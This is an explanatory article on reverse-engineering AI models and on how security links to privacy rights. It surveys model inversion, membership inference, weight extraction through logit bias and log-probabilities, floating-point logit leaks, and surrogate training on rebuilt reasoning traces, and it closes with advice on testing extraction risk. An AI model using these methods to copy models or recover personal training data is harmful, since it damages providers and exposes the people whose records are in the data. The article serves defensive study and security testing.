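# Protecting AI systems against reverse engineering, and the link between security and privacy rights

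## What reverse engineering an AI model means, and how security and privacy are connected

Reverse engineering means figuring out how a finished product works by studying it from the outside. With an AI model, an outsider sends questions and studies the answers, or only watches the network traffic, and tries to infer what the owner keeps secret: the numbers that determine the model's behaviour, the instructions that steer it, or the data it learned from. *Towards Reverse Engineering of Language Models* (Ti, Ye and colleagues, 2025) surveys more than 130 papers on such attacks and takes the term "reverse engineering" from software analysis.

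Protecting AI models against reverse engineering is partly a matter of computer security and partly one of privacy law. A company loses an investment when its model leaks, but extracting a patient's record from a model also violates the patient's privacy, which human rights law protects. The same measure sometimes protects both the company and the people whose data is in the model, but some measures that protect the company work by collecting more data about its users.

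### One question, from the keyboard to the log

Suppose a pharmacy chain offers a chat assistant on its website. The chain rents the underlying model from a provider, the organisation that runs it. The website connects to the model through an API, an interface that lets other programs send the model questions and receive its answers. A customer asks the assistant whether they can take ibuprofen with their blood pressure tablets.

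Before the question reaches the model, the pharmacy's software puts a system prompt in front of it, containing instructions that the customer does not normally see. These might tell the model to recommend certain products or to pass difficult cases to a pharmacist. The software may also add documents, such as the customer's prescription record. The model receives all of this as one run of text, and any part of it can appear in an answer. In its catalogue of attacks on machine learning, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) traces many weaknesses of language-model applications to the fact that instructions and data share a channel.

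Next, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with a number. The outsider learns little at this point beyond the token count, which usually appears on an API customer's bill. Someone watching the encrypted connection cannot read the tokens but can record the size and timing of the packets. Leaks that come from how a system runs, rather than from what it answers, are called side channels.

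The model then passes the tokens through its weights (also called parameters), the numbers it learned in training, and produces a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns these scores into probabilities. The probability of token *i*, with score *z_i*, is exp(*z_i*) divided by the sum of exp(*z_j*) over all tokens *j*. Software picks one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. A chat window shows only the chosen token. Some APIs also return the logarithms of the most likely tokens' probabilities, which reveals much more to an outsider because it shows how likely each of those tokens was.

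Many models first write a reasoning trace, the text they produce while working towards an answer. They generate it token by token, like the rest of their output, but providers often hide it or show only a summary. The final answer is the only stage that everyone with access to the assistant sees in full.

The provider or the pharmacy, and often both, then store the question and the answer in a log, typically with an account name and a time. No outsider should see this log. *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, 2015) counts query logs among the things that a careless provider might lose to insiders or intruders. For the customer, the log is probably the most sensitive item in the chain, since it connects a name with a medical condition.

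### What an attacker is after

Ti and colleagues write the attacker's task as R(*f*) = (D̂, M̂), where *f* is the interface, D̂ is an estimate of the data, and M̂ is an estimate of the model. Data leaks and model leaks harm different people, so it is useful to consider them separately.

Behaviour here covers the model's abilities, weights, hidden instructions and hidden reasoning. The provider or the developer bears the loss. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) describes money as the plainest motive, since a customer who can copy a model stops paying for each query. The paper also discusses spam and fraud filters, which an adversary who has learned the model can often evade.

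Data includes the records the model learned from and the conversations people have with it. Exposing this data harms the people it describes, who may never have heard of the model.

Some secrets could be classed as either data or behaviour. Ti and colleagues class the system prompt as data because it is technically an input. A defender will usually want to treat it as behaviour, since it is a commercial secret about how a product works, unless the developer has put somebody's personal details into it. NIST places both categories under one heading, "privacy compromise", so a company's stolen weights and a patient's stolen record both count as privacy losses. NIST adds that a leak of model information may also count as a privacy event in the ordinary sense when it leads to individual harm, such as identity theft.

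Tramèr and colleagues observed that many attacks on training data work better when the attacker has the whole model, so copying a model can be a step towards exposing information about the people in its training data. For one type of model, kernel logistic regression, the copy revealed significant information about individual training records without any further attack, because such a model contains training records. Protecting a model against copying therefore also helps protect the people whose data it was trained on.

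However, defenses that protect the privacy of training data do not necessarily protect the model from being copied. Differential privacy sets a mathematical bound on how much any one record can change the result of a computation, and so limits what an attacker can learn about a person in the training set. NIST notes that it gives no guarantee against copying the model.

### Inversion, extraction, membership and memorisation

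Researchers worked out three of the main attacks on commercial prediction services between 2015 and 2017, before chatbots were common.

Model inversion means reconstructing features of training data or inputs from a model's outputs or internal representations. In an early case, the model suggested a starting dose of the drug warfarin from a patient's history and genetic markers. An attacker who knew the dose and most of the history could try each possible value of a genetic marker and keep the one that fitted best. This works only when there are few values to try. In their 2015 paper, Fredrikson and colleagues extended the idea to face recognition, where an input has about 10,000 pixel values and there are too many combinations to try. The systems they studied returned a confidence value with each name, so an attacker could search for a person's face by adjusting the pixels in whichever direction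 raised the confidence for that person's name.

Paid online workers then tried to pick the person out of a line-up using the recovered picture. For the simplest of three recognition models, the average worker succeeded more than 80% of the time and the most skilled close to 95%. The other two models gave worse pictures, but workers still did far better than chance. NIST notes that this kind of inversion produces a typical member of a class, not an actual training photograph. But if each class is one named person, a typical picture is enough to recognise them.

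Model extraction means copying a model's behaviour or recovering its parameters by querying it. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the general form. An attacker with a limited number of queries, called the query budget, sends prompts *x*, records the answers *M(x)*, and trains a surrogate model to minimise the total discrepancy between its answers and the recorded ones. Training one model on another's outputs is also an ordinary engineering technique called distillation, which is legitimate when the owner permits it. Tramèr and colleagues showed in 2016 that for simple models an attacker can go beyond imitation and find the parameters by solving a set of equations. They demonstrated attacks on Amazon's and BigML's services, targeting models they had trained in their own accounts.

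Zhao and colleagues use "model extraction" more broadly, to include recovering training data and prompts. The narrower meaning is safer for planning defences because, as NIST notes about differential privacy, a control that protects the data may do nothing to protect the model.

Membership inference means working out whether a given record was in a model's training data. Shokri and colleagues posed the question in this form in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2016; final version 2017) and tested it on classifiers from commercial services. They trained a second model to recognise how the target model responds to records it was trained on. The attacker already holds the record, so the harm comes from what membership implies about the person. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a rare disease, anyone who learns that a neighbour's record was in the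 training set also learns the neighbour's diagnosis.

Memorisation, unlike these, is a property of the model. The model retains particular training examples, and someone can get it to reproduce them. This became a prominent worry with language models because their output is text and can repeat the training text word for word. Ti and colleagues trace the practical demonstration to 2021, when researchers extracted memorised passages from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, by querying it repeatedly. Anyone who recovers a name and telephone number this way does not have to reconstruct them.

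### Levels of access

How far any of these attacks gets depends heavily on what the outsider can observe. Four situations cover most systems.

| Level of access | What the outsider has | What remains secret |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | The written answers | Scores, weights, hidden text, training data, other people's conversations |
| Text with scores | The answers plus probabilities or confidence values | Weights, hidden text, training data, other people's conversations, though the scores carry traces of the first three |
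| Shared hardware | A place on the same machine, or a view of its memory, caches or timing | Whatever the hardware and its software keep properly apart |
| Downloaded weights | The complete model | Training data, and conversations on other people's copies |

The step from text to scores is the one a provider controls most directly. Withholding the scores makes a model harder to copy but doesn't prevent copying. When Tramèr and colleagues attacked several types of model using only class labels, their copies still agreed with the original on more than 99% of possible inputs, though the attacks needed up to 100 times as many queries as attacks that used scores. Needing more queries may deter a casual attacker but is unlikely to stop a determined one. Scores also put users' privacy at risk. Ti and colleagues describe work in which an eavesdropper trains a separate model to guess the prompt from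 the probabilities for the next token.

Fredrikson and colleagues showed that a downloaded model can reveal much more about the people in its training data than its predictions alone. They studied decision trees, models that classify by a series of yes-or-no splits, built from lifestyle surveys and published on BigML. The older inversion method, which used only predictions, would wrongly indicate that a known participant had watched pornographic videos in the past year almost 60% of the time. The downloadable version of a tree also listed how many training records followed each path, which nobody had thought of as sensitive. A new method that used these counts produced no false accusations against participants on the two trees the researchers tested. It did noticeably worse on people outside the training data, so the people at risk were those whose answers had been used to build the model.

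Shared hardware is hard to rank among the others because the attacker may never query the model. Ti and colleagues list studies in which researchers recovered other users' inputs from the local memory of graphics processors and from caches shared between users to save computation. In the pharmacy example, the attacker would be another customer sharing the provider's machine.

Once anyone can download the weights, the model itself is no longer secret, but Ti and colleagues point out that data can still be recovered at every level. Releasing a model openly therefore ends the provider's concern about copying, while the privacy risk to people whose data is in the training set stays the same or grows.

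The term "black-box" can mislead because papers define it differently. Ti and colleagues use it for text-only access and call access that includes probabilities "grey-box". Nine years earlier, Tramèr and colleagues called both "black-box", provided that the customer could not download the model. A claim that a system withstands black-box attacks therefore means little unless the reader knows which outputs the testers received.

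### The right to privacy, and whether it includes a lock

The modern right to privacy starts from Article 12 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948, which protects people from arbitrary interference with their privacy, family, home or correspondence. The Declaration is not a treaty, but the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights is, and its Article 17 repeats the protection in nearly the same words and extends it to unlawful interference. In the Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union, Article 7 protects private and family life, home and communications, while Article 8 separately protects personal data, meaning information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Article 8 requires that this data be processed fairly, for specified purposes, and on the basis of consent or another ground in law. It therefore covers even information that is not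 intimate, such as a delivery address in a training set.

Most of this language concerns interference and reads as a list of things governments must not do. It is less obvious that failing to secure private information also violates the right. The European Court of Human Rights faced almost exactly that question in *I v. Finland* (2008), under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which guarantees respect for private life.

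The applicant worked as a nurse in the eye clinic of a Finnish public hospital between 1989 and 1994, while another clinic there treated her for HIV. Early in 1992 she began to suspect that her colleagues knew. At that time all hospital staff could open the patient register. When she later asked who had looked at her file, the hospital could not tell her, because the system kept only the five most recent consultations and recorded the working unit, not the person. Even this record was erased when the file went back to the archive. She sued, and the Finnish Court of Appeal believed her account of her colleagues' hints and remarks but found no firm evidence that anyone had read the file unlawfully. She lost and had to pay the other side's costs.

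The European court found unanimously that Finland had violated her right, although nobody had proved that an unauthorised person opened her record. It reasoned that states must actively secure respect for private life as well as refrain from interfering with it. Finnish law already required the keeper of a register to secure it against unlawful access, and the hospital had not complied. She would have stood a better chance in court if the hospital had limited access to the staff treating her or logged everyone who opened the file, so the court considered it wrong to make her carry the burden of proof. Being able to sue for damages afterwards was not enough. The court called for "practical and effective protection to exclude any possibility of unauthorised access". It awarded her €8,000 for distress, plus her legal costs.

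No computer system meets that standard if it is taken literally. The finding is narrower, because the court treated it as decisive that the records system broke a security rule already set by national law. The hospital was also public, so the state was directly responsible for its acts. A private AI provider is in a different position, although the court did say that a state's positive obligations can extend to relations between private individuals. Still, in any system that holds personal data, poor security can breach the right by itself, before anyone demonstrates a leak.

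Part of the missing safeguard in this case was a security log of staff activity, which would have protected the patient while storing little more than names and times. The security log in the pharmacy example has nearly the opposite effect on privacy, because it records the customer's activity and stores the medical information itself.

### Who may know, and who can find out

In *Privacy versus security* (2013), the legal scholar Derek Bambauer defines privacy as the question of who may legitimately access or alter information, and security as the means of enforcing the answer. The two constrain each other. If a single password opens an entire medical record, a dermatologist can't be allowed to see a patient's use of sunscreen but not of antidepressants. The same problem arises if a hospital trains one model on every department's records, because the model's weights carry no permissions for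 individual readers.

*I v. Finland* fits this account well. Finland had properly decided, as a matter of privacy, that only the staff treating a patient should see the record, but enforcement failed.

Privacy can also be violated without a security breach. Acxiom, an American data broker, gave a defence contractor the Social Security numbers of passengers on the airline JetBlue, and the contractor put one of them into a presentation that soon became public. Acxiom's security was very poor in those years. Hackers broke in during 2002 and 2003, and the company learned of it from the police. But better security would not have helped the passengers, because Acxiom handed the numbers over on purpose. An AI provider with perfectly secure servers could also violate its customers' privacy by training a model on their conversations without the right to do so.

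Bambauer concludes that the law should punish security failures more readily and more harshly than privacy failures. According to the abstract of *Privacy versus security*, this is because a security flaw raises no competing moral claims and leaves every party worse off. That seems right for Acxiom's unencrypted file transfers, but less so for many choices an AI provider faces, where somebody benefits from the weaker setting. For example, removing probability scores hurts researchers and developers who use them for honest work.

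Solove and Hartzog, in *Breached!* (2022), quote Bambauer's distinction but warn against making it rigid. They argue that security involves difficult trade-offs of its own, and they prefer to treat it as one part of privacy. Their main example is the US Office of Personnel Management, which held nearly 21.5 million records of background checks on federal employees and retirees. The checks were a security measure to keep people vulnerable to blackmail or foreign pressure out of sensitive posts. They also seriously intruded on privacy, with questions about debts, drinking, drug use, crime and mental health, and the files covered 1.8 million spouses, children and other relatives of applicants for security clearance. Hackers then stole the files, which could be used to blackmail the people in them.

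The failure was partly technical. Auditors had recommended multi-factor authentication, which requires more than a password, but the agency had not introduced it. Solove and Hartzog, however, attribute much of the damage to the agency's privacy decisions. It kept decades of records in one place and had no basic inventory of its own servers and databases. If it had collected less data and deleted it regularly, the same break-in would have done less harm. This is a good reason to decide what data to keep before the security design is finished.

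AI providers face a smaller version of the same choice. NIST lists logging user activity and verifying users' identities among the defences against people who attack a model through its prompts. Both measures help to catch attackers, but they also collect information about everyone else. *Deconstructing the Relationship Between Privacy and Security* sorts measures by their effect on privacy and security, and classes an employer's inspection of encrypted staff traffic to detect intruders as a compromise that improves both. An employee who checks a medical result at work might disagree, and so might the pharmacy's customer if the AI provider scans every conversation for signs of organised copying.

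## Testing how much of a model an outsider can copy

A provider can test how easily outsiders could copy its model by trying to copy it first. It can treat each answer as an equation and solve for the weights, or it can train a surrogate model on the answers without recovering the weights. Solving equations gives exact results, but on commercial language models it has recovered only one layer of the network. Training a surrogate captures more of the behaviour, but it is hard to tell how much of the surrogate's skill came from the target and how much it already had.

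### Solving for the weights

The easiest model to copy with equations is a logistic regression. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and converts the total into a probability. With two inputs, the total is *t* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b*, and the probability is *p* = 1/(1 + exp(−*t*)). Tramèr and colleagues pointed out that anyone who sees the probability can reverse the last step, because *t* = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Each answer from the model then gives a linear equation in the unknown weights and bias.

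Suppose a model returns these three scores:

| Input (*x*₁, *x*₂) | Score *p* | ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0 | *b* = 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0.731 | 1 | *w*₁ = 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0.881 | 2 | *w*₂ = 2 |

The attacker now has the whole model and can compute any other score without further queries, such as 0.953 for the input (1, 1). A model with *d* inputs has *d* weights and one bias, so *d* + 1 queries are enough if each adds information the others lack. The models Tramèr and colleagues copied this way needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies agreed with the originals on every input they tested. At Google's 2016 prices, copying a model this way cost less than ten cents. The number of queries doesn't depend on the size of the training set.

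Neural networks have no such direct solution, so the attacker has to fit the unknowns numerically. Tramèr and colleagues tried this on a small network with 2,225 parameters. After 1,112 queries, their copy matched the original on 98.2% of realistic test inputs but only 94.3% of inputs spread evenly over the full range the model accepts. After 11,125 queries, both figures were above 99.9%. An attacker who only wants to serve ordinary customers can tolerate errors on unusual inputs, but one looking for a way past a fraud filter probably needs the copy to be accurate on those too.

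Copying a model also lets an attacker carry out some attacks on people's data with fewer queries. Tramèr and colleagues tested this on a face recognition model trained on 40 people. Reconstructing every face by model inversion would have required about 800,000 queries to the service. They instead copied the model with 41,216 queries and ran the inversion on the copy, and the faces looked the same as those from the original. A privacy test based only on direct inversion would have overstated the number of queries an attacker needs about twentyfold.

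Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, extended exact recovery to networks with one hidden layer, using raw scores in 64-bit precision. They also proved that recovering some of these networks takes a number of queries that grows exponentially with the network's width, so no method can recover every network efficiently. Large language models are harder to recover because an attacker has to send whole tokens and can't make tiny changes to an input to see their effect, because the models contain components that the older methods can't handle, and because they are far larger.

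### Recovering a language model's output layer

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, got around some of this by starting at the end of the network. Just before it produces logits, a language model represents the text so far as a list of *h* numbers, called the hidden state, where *h* is the model's hidden width. The last layer multiplies this list by a matrix **W** with one row for each token in the vocabulary. The vocabulary is much larger than the hidden width. In the paper's example, the open LLaMA models have vocabularies of 32,000 tokens and hidden widths between 4,096 and 8,192.

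A toy model shows why this difference in size is a weakness. It has three tokens, a width of two, and a matrix with the rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The hidden state (2, 1) produces the logits (2, 1, 3), and (1, 4) produces (1, 4, 5). The third logit always equals the sum of the other two, so every logit vector lies on the same plane in three-dimensional space. Someone who doesn't know the width can find it by stacking logit vectors into a matrix and counting how many are linearly independent. This count, called the rank of the matrix, never exceeds two, however many vectors they collect.

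At full size, too, the stacked logits **Q** equal **W** times **H**, where **H** contains the hidden states, so the rank of **Q** cannot exceed *h*. The rank reaches *h* once the attacker has sent at least *h* sufficiently varied prompts, as long as **W** has rank *h*.

Rounding errors complicate the counting because they make every vector look slightly independent of the rest. Singular value decomposition addresses this by splitting the matrix into separate directions and giving each a size, called its singular value. Directions created by rounding have tiny values compared with the real ones, so the attacker looks for the steepest drop to separate them. Carlini and colleagues tested the method on six open models and found the width to within one for five of them. For GPT-2 Small, they got 757 instead of 768, apparently because the model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

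The decomposition also yields the layer, but only as **W** multiplied by an unknown *h* × *h* matrix. No number of queries can fully remove this ambiguity, because if a provider rotated all the hidden states and applied the opposite rotation to **W**, the model's answers would stay the same.

Carlini and colleagues knew of no commercial API that returned full logits, but several returned the log-probabilities of the top few tokens and let customers set a logit bias, a number added to a chosen token's logit. The pharmacy in the earlier example might use a negative bias to keep a competitor's brand name out of the answers. An attacker can use a positive bias to lift unlikely tokens into the visible top five, note their log-probabilities, and subtract the bias. Repeating this for the whole vocabulary, a few tokens at a time, gives the complete logit vector, except for one constant shared by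 all the tokens.

With OpenAI's permission, the researchers tried this on five of its models.

| OpenAI model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

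OpenAI confirmed all five widths. The estimates are for attacks that Carlini and colleagues chose not to carry out, to keep the weights secure. They saw no immediate practical use for the stolen layer, although the width is a clue to a model's total size. The result was alarming mainly because nobody had extracted exact weights from a commercial language model before.

OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs in response, to block the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues suggest that a provider could replace logit bias with a list of banned tokens, or refuse requests that combine logit bias with log-probabilities, since the attack is about ten times cheaper with both. They also suggest limiting the number of biased queries about any one prompt. An attacker could get past that limit by using many accounts unless the provider pooled the queries of all its users, which the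 researchers warn would carry significant privacy risks.

### What outsiders could still recover in 2025 and 2026

The API changes did not fully close the leak. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) describes an OpenAI API that still offered logit bias and the log-probability of the most likely token. A customer could search for the smallest bias that made the model choose a different token, then calculate that token's log-probability from it. Later that year, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) noted in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* that OpenAI's Completions and Chat Completions interfaces still let customers work out the log-probability of any token.

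Finlayson and colleagues also measured how hard it would be to determine the layer more exactly. Nearly all current models scale the hidden state to a fixed length before the last layer, which puts it on the surface of a sphere. The last layer then stretches the sphere into a many-dimensional ellipse, and fitting that ellipse removes about half of the ambiguity in **W**. They fitted it for a model with one million parameters and a width of 64. But the number of queries grows slightly faster than the cube of the width, and the computing time grows with the sixth power of the width. Going from a width of 64 to 4,096 multiplies the computing time by about 69 billion, so the fit is not yet feasible on a production model.

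Hiding log-probabilities altogether slows an attacker who can still set biases, but does not stop them from recovering logits. Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker who sees only the chosen token needs about 3.7 queries per logit, compared with a quarter of a query when log-probabilities are visible. Their method leaves the constant shared by all the logits unknown. *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (Chen and Gong, 2026) recovers the constant as well by exploiting how computers round numbers. The gap between neighbouring numbers that a computer can store doubles at every power of two. The logits (30, 28) and (29.875, 27.875) give exactly the same probabilities, but a well-chosen pair of biases lifts one set to 32, where rounding is coarser, and leaves the other just below it, so the attacker can tell them apart by which token is chosen.

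An attacker can recover two logits exactly with at most 52 queries under fairly strict conditions, including that the model always picks the top token and the attacker knows the rough range of the logits. An adaptive version of the attack worked on all 128 test inputs in each of three widely used serving programs running a small Qwen model. Chen and Gong also extracted the whole output layer of another small model, again up to an unknown matrix, using only the tokens the model chose. To fix the leak, they subtract the largest logit from all the others before adding any bias. In controlled tests, this removed every trace of the constant and left the model's token choices unchanged. Customers who can set biases freely can still recover the differences between logits.

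Adding random noise to the logits is another defence, and it protects a model's weights better than it hides the model's width. In *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, Khilar (2026) added increasing amounts of noise to a toy model's logits. The error in the recovered layer grew in proportion to the noise, but the method found the correct width of 64 at every noise level, even when the noise was as large as the logits.

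Khilar also argues that the attack stops at the last layer because many different inner layers produce exactly the same outputs. In one toy example, an attacker could alter 1,792 of the 2,048 parameters in an inner matrix without changing any answer, because no possible input used them. This is only partly reassuring for a provider, since a copier can do without parameters that never affect an answer.

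Researchers have recovered deeper parts of a model by assuming a less restricted interface. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision*, Zheng, Chen and Dong (2026) recovered a complete transformer block, the unit that language models stack dozens of times, with up to about 1.05 million parameters. At that size they needed less than half a query per parameter, and the method worked with the low-precision arithmetic that real services use. However, their attacker knows the architecture, sends arbitrary lists of numbers in place of tokens, and receives the block's raw output. They tested only synthetic blocks, one at a time. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026), which studies a simplified version of the problem theoretically, claims no immediate implications.

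This kind of approach does not work through a chat window. It would be relevant to a service that exchanges internal vectors with its customers, for example because part of the model runs on their devices. These methods do not work on an API that returns only text and offers no logit bias, although Carlini and colleagues suspect that free control over other sampling settings could leak logits too.

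### Training a surrogate

Training a surrogate model requires none of these special outputs. The attacker chooses questions, collects the target's answers, trains the surrogate on them and evaluates it on new questions. This is usually the more realistic threat to a company's product because it works with plain text and requires no knowledge of the target's architecture.

Jagielski and colleagues distinguish two ways a surrogate can be a good copy. Accuracy is the share of test questions it answers correctly, and fidelity is the share on which it gives the same answer as the target, right or wrong. Suppose the target answers 90 out of 100 questions correctly. A surrogate that repeats all its answers, including the ten mistakes, has 90% accuracy and 100% fidelity, while one that answers every question correctly has 100% accuracy and 90% fidelity. A competitor would prefer the more accurate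 surrogate, but someone who wants to rehearse attacks on the target, or to test whether a person's record was in its training data, would prefer the one with higher fidelity.

In their largest experiment, the target was an image classifier trained on a billion Instagram pictures. The attacker had unlabeled public pictures and used the target to label about 130,000 of them. The best resulting surrogate had the right label among its top five guesses 86.2% of the time. The same network trained on the ordinary public labels reached 85.1%, so access to the target added about one percentage point.

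In experiments on smaller image sets, the number of queries needed to copy a model depended heavily on the attacker's skill. An attacker using a training method that also learns from unlabelled pictures reached 88.0% accuracy on a standard ten-class task with 250 queries. Ordinary training on the target's labels reached only 86.5% with 4,000 queries. A defender who tested only the ordinary method would have thought that copying the model took at least sixteen times as many queries as it did.

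This kind of attack cannot produce a copy that always agrees with the target model. Jagielski and colleagues retrained a clothing classifier on the target's own training data, and the copy agreed with the target on 93.4% of test pictures. When they also reused the target's random starting values and the order of its training examples, agreement rose only to 93.7%. Small random differences in the hardware's calculations caused the remaining disagreement.

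### Whether imitation copies ability or only style

With language models, the surrogate is usually already a capable model, and researchers disagree about what imitation adds. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) argues that it adds mostly style and persona. Open models trained on a commercial model's outputs also followed instructions better, but they fell short on factual accuracy, coding and problem solving, which paid raters had trouble noticing. The paper concludes that a company can protect its lead by training a strong base model, meaning the model before final tuning. It also says that if two groups have equally good base models, one can easily mimic the other's behaviour.

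That paper predates commercial models that write long reasoning traces. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, tested whether hiding the traces prevents copying. They trained a model, the inverter, to rebuild reasoning traces from a question, its answer and a short summary of the reasoning, using an open "helper" model whose traces anyone can read. They then put 10,000 questions to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, which returns only answers and summaries, and had the inverter write plausible reasoning for each answer. They trained a surrogate model on these invented traces and GPT-5.4 mini's answers.

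The helper was either the strong open model DeepSeek-R1 or a much weaker relative of it. The table shows the percentage of problems solved by one surrogate, the small open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. MATH500 tests competition mathematics, JEEBench tests physics, chemistry and mathematics, and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

| What the surrogate was trained on | MATH500 | JEEBench | LiveCodeBench |
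|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 71.2 | 28.3 | 28.9 |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers | 68.4 | 27.6 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers and summaries | 19.8 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| Strong helper's own traces | 72.2 | 43.7 | 33.2 |
| Rebuilt traces, strong helper | 76.0 | 43.7 | 28.9 |
| Weak helper's own traces | 63.2 | 19.7 | 22.9 |
| Rebuilt traces, weak helper | 73.2 | 31.6 | 25.6 |
| *For comparison: GPT-5.4 mini itself* | 91.4 | 85.1 | 66.9 |

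Training on rebuilt traces raised Qwen's MATH500 score by 4.8 points, to 76.0%. The headline gain is larger because it is measured against the 68.4% Qwen scored after training on answers alone, which had made it worse. Rebuilt traces beat the strong helper's own traces, which anyone can train on without using GPT-5.4 mini, by 3.8 points on MATH500. The two did equally well on JEEBench, and the helper's traces did better on programming. The attacker had little to gain here because the helper, DeepSeek-R1, is about as good as GPT-5.4 mini on these tests.

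The comparison using the weak helper is more informative. The helper's own traces lowered Qwen's scores on the first two tests to 63.2% and 19.7%, while rebuilt traces raised them to 73.2% and 31.6%. Most of that difference presumably came from GPT-5.4 mini's answers and summaries. Even with the rebuilt traces, Qwen scored only two or three points higher than it had at the start, and far below the target.

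These numbers would probably be worse for the provider if the outsider could make more queries. With the strong helper, MATH500 accuracy rose from 67.0% after 5,000 queries to 80.8% after 15,000, and 10,000 queries cost only $173.28. The invented reasoning also doesn't have to match the target's own reasoning. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1 as the target to compare rebuilt traces with real ones. Qwen sometimes learned more from the rebuilt traces, possibly because the real ones include dead ends.

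In *RECAST*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) applied a similar idea to newer closed models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, using final answers without any summary. They checked their pipeline on a single mathematics problem and report no gain in a surrogate's ability, so this shows only that the method produces training data that looks usable. Attackers may not always need to reconstruct hidden reasoning, since Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) recovered it directly in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*.

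*The False Promise* still seems right that a surrogate's ability depends mostly on its base model. Its pessimism about problem solving now looks too general, because training a small model on reasoning rebuilt from a target's answers can improve its performance in mathematics and science. Hiding the target's reasoning undermines the simplest form of copying, as the rows for plain answers and summaries show, but it did not stop an attacker willing to do one extra round of training.

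### How to run an extraction test

*I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) reviews 47 papers on copying image classifiers and finds that few of the results can be fairly compared. Researchers made different assumptions about what the attacker knows, and often didn't state them. In 29 papers, it was unclear whether the surrogate (the attacker's copy) was trained from scratch or started from a pre-trained model. Most of the review's advice also applies to language models.

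A tester should therefore begin by writing down what the attacker knows, what data and models they have, how many queries they can make and which outputs they receive. The outputs should include everything a paying customer can get from the API, including through rarely used settings. Even billing information can help an attacker. Zhang and colleagues used the reported number of reasoning tokens to estimate how heavily GPT-5.4 mini's summaries compress its reasoning, and imitated that compression when they trained their inverter.

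The central comparison needs matched budgets. The tester takes one base model and trains several versions of it with the same number of examples, the same computing power and the same care over tuning:

- one version gets no further training;
- one learns from public data or from the outputs of an open model;
- one learns from the target's plain answers;
- one learns from everything the target reveals, with the best reconstruction methods available.

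The leak is the difference in score between the best version that used the target and the best one that didn't. In the experiment with GPT-5.4 mini and the strong helper, the leak was 3.8 points on MATH500, about half the headline figure. Any further queries the tester makes to the target to choose between versions also count towards the budget. Repeating the test at several budgets is also worthwhile, since a single figure can't show whether the surrogate was still improving.

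The test questions have to be new to every model involved. Oliynyk and colleagues recommend checking for accidental overlap between the attacker's data and the target's training or test data. Zhang and colleagues suspect that their base model, Qwen, had already been optimised for MATH500, which would leave less room for improvement and make the target look harder to copy. For the pharmacy assistant, pharmacists could write new questions about drug interactions, with an answer key. Real customer conversations would be a poor substitute, because the test would put people's medical questions into a new model and new files.

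Tests should score ability and fidelity separately and report the target's own accuracy alongside them. Two language models rarely produce the same sentence, so fidelity is easiest to measure on questions with a definite answer. The questions that the target gets wrong are the most informative. If two unrelated models both answer a four-option question incorrectly, they would pick the same wrong option about a third of the time, assuming each wrong option is equally likely to be chosen. Agreement well above that suggests copying, or at least a common source. Style should also be scored separately, because raters who judge by general impression may credit a surrogate with ability it doesn't have.

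Cost is harder to measure than the scores. A useful measure is the cost of reaching a given score with the target's help, divided by the cost of reaching it without. If the ratio is well below one, copying saves money. Both costs should include training, staff time and failed attempts as well as query fees. The $173.28 that Zhang and colleagues report covers only the queries, not the eight graphics processors on which they trained and tested their models. The fair comparison is with the cheapest other way of raising Qwen's score from 71.2% to 76.0%, not with building GPT-5.4 mini from scratch, because the surrogate came nowhere near matching that model.

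Most mistakes in such a test make the target look safer than it is. A tester who stopped at 5,000 queries in that experiment would have seen a surrogate that did worse than the untrained model. Poorly chosen queries can also mislead. In the image studies, attackers with real pictures mostly needed fewer than 50,000 queries, while those with artificial ones usually needed millions. Badly formatted training data can cause similar errors. Qwen's LiveCodeBench score fell from 28.9% to 0.8% after training on plain answers, more likely because the data was badly prepared than because the target was well protected. With another small model, Zhang and colleagues raised the score on a different programming test from 20.7% to 51.2% just by leaving out the rebuilt reasoning for coding questions. A tester who expects 100% fidelity may also dismiss a surrogate at 93%, even though a model retrained on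 the target's own data might do no better.

Defences need particularly tough testing, because an attack designed for an unprotected model may fail against a protected one for trivial reasons. Letting the attacker adapt to the defence is already standard in research on inputs that trick classifiers, and Oliynyk and colleagues want the same for model copying. This means telling the people who play the attacker exactly how the defence works and giving them time to find a way around it.

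## Protecting hidden instructions and hidden reasoning

Besides the model itself, a provider wants to protect the system prompt and the reasoning trace, which customers don't normally see. This text is harder to hide than the weights, which never pass through the conversation. The model has to read its instructions and earlier reasoning to use them, and it can repeat anything it reads.

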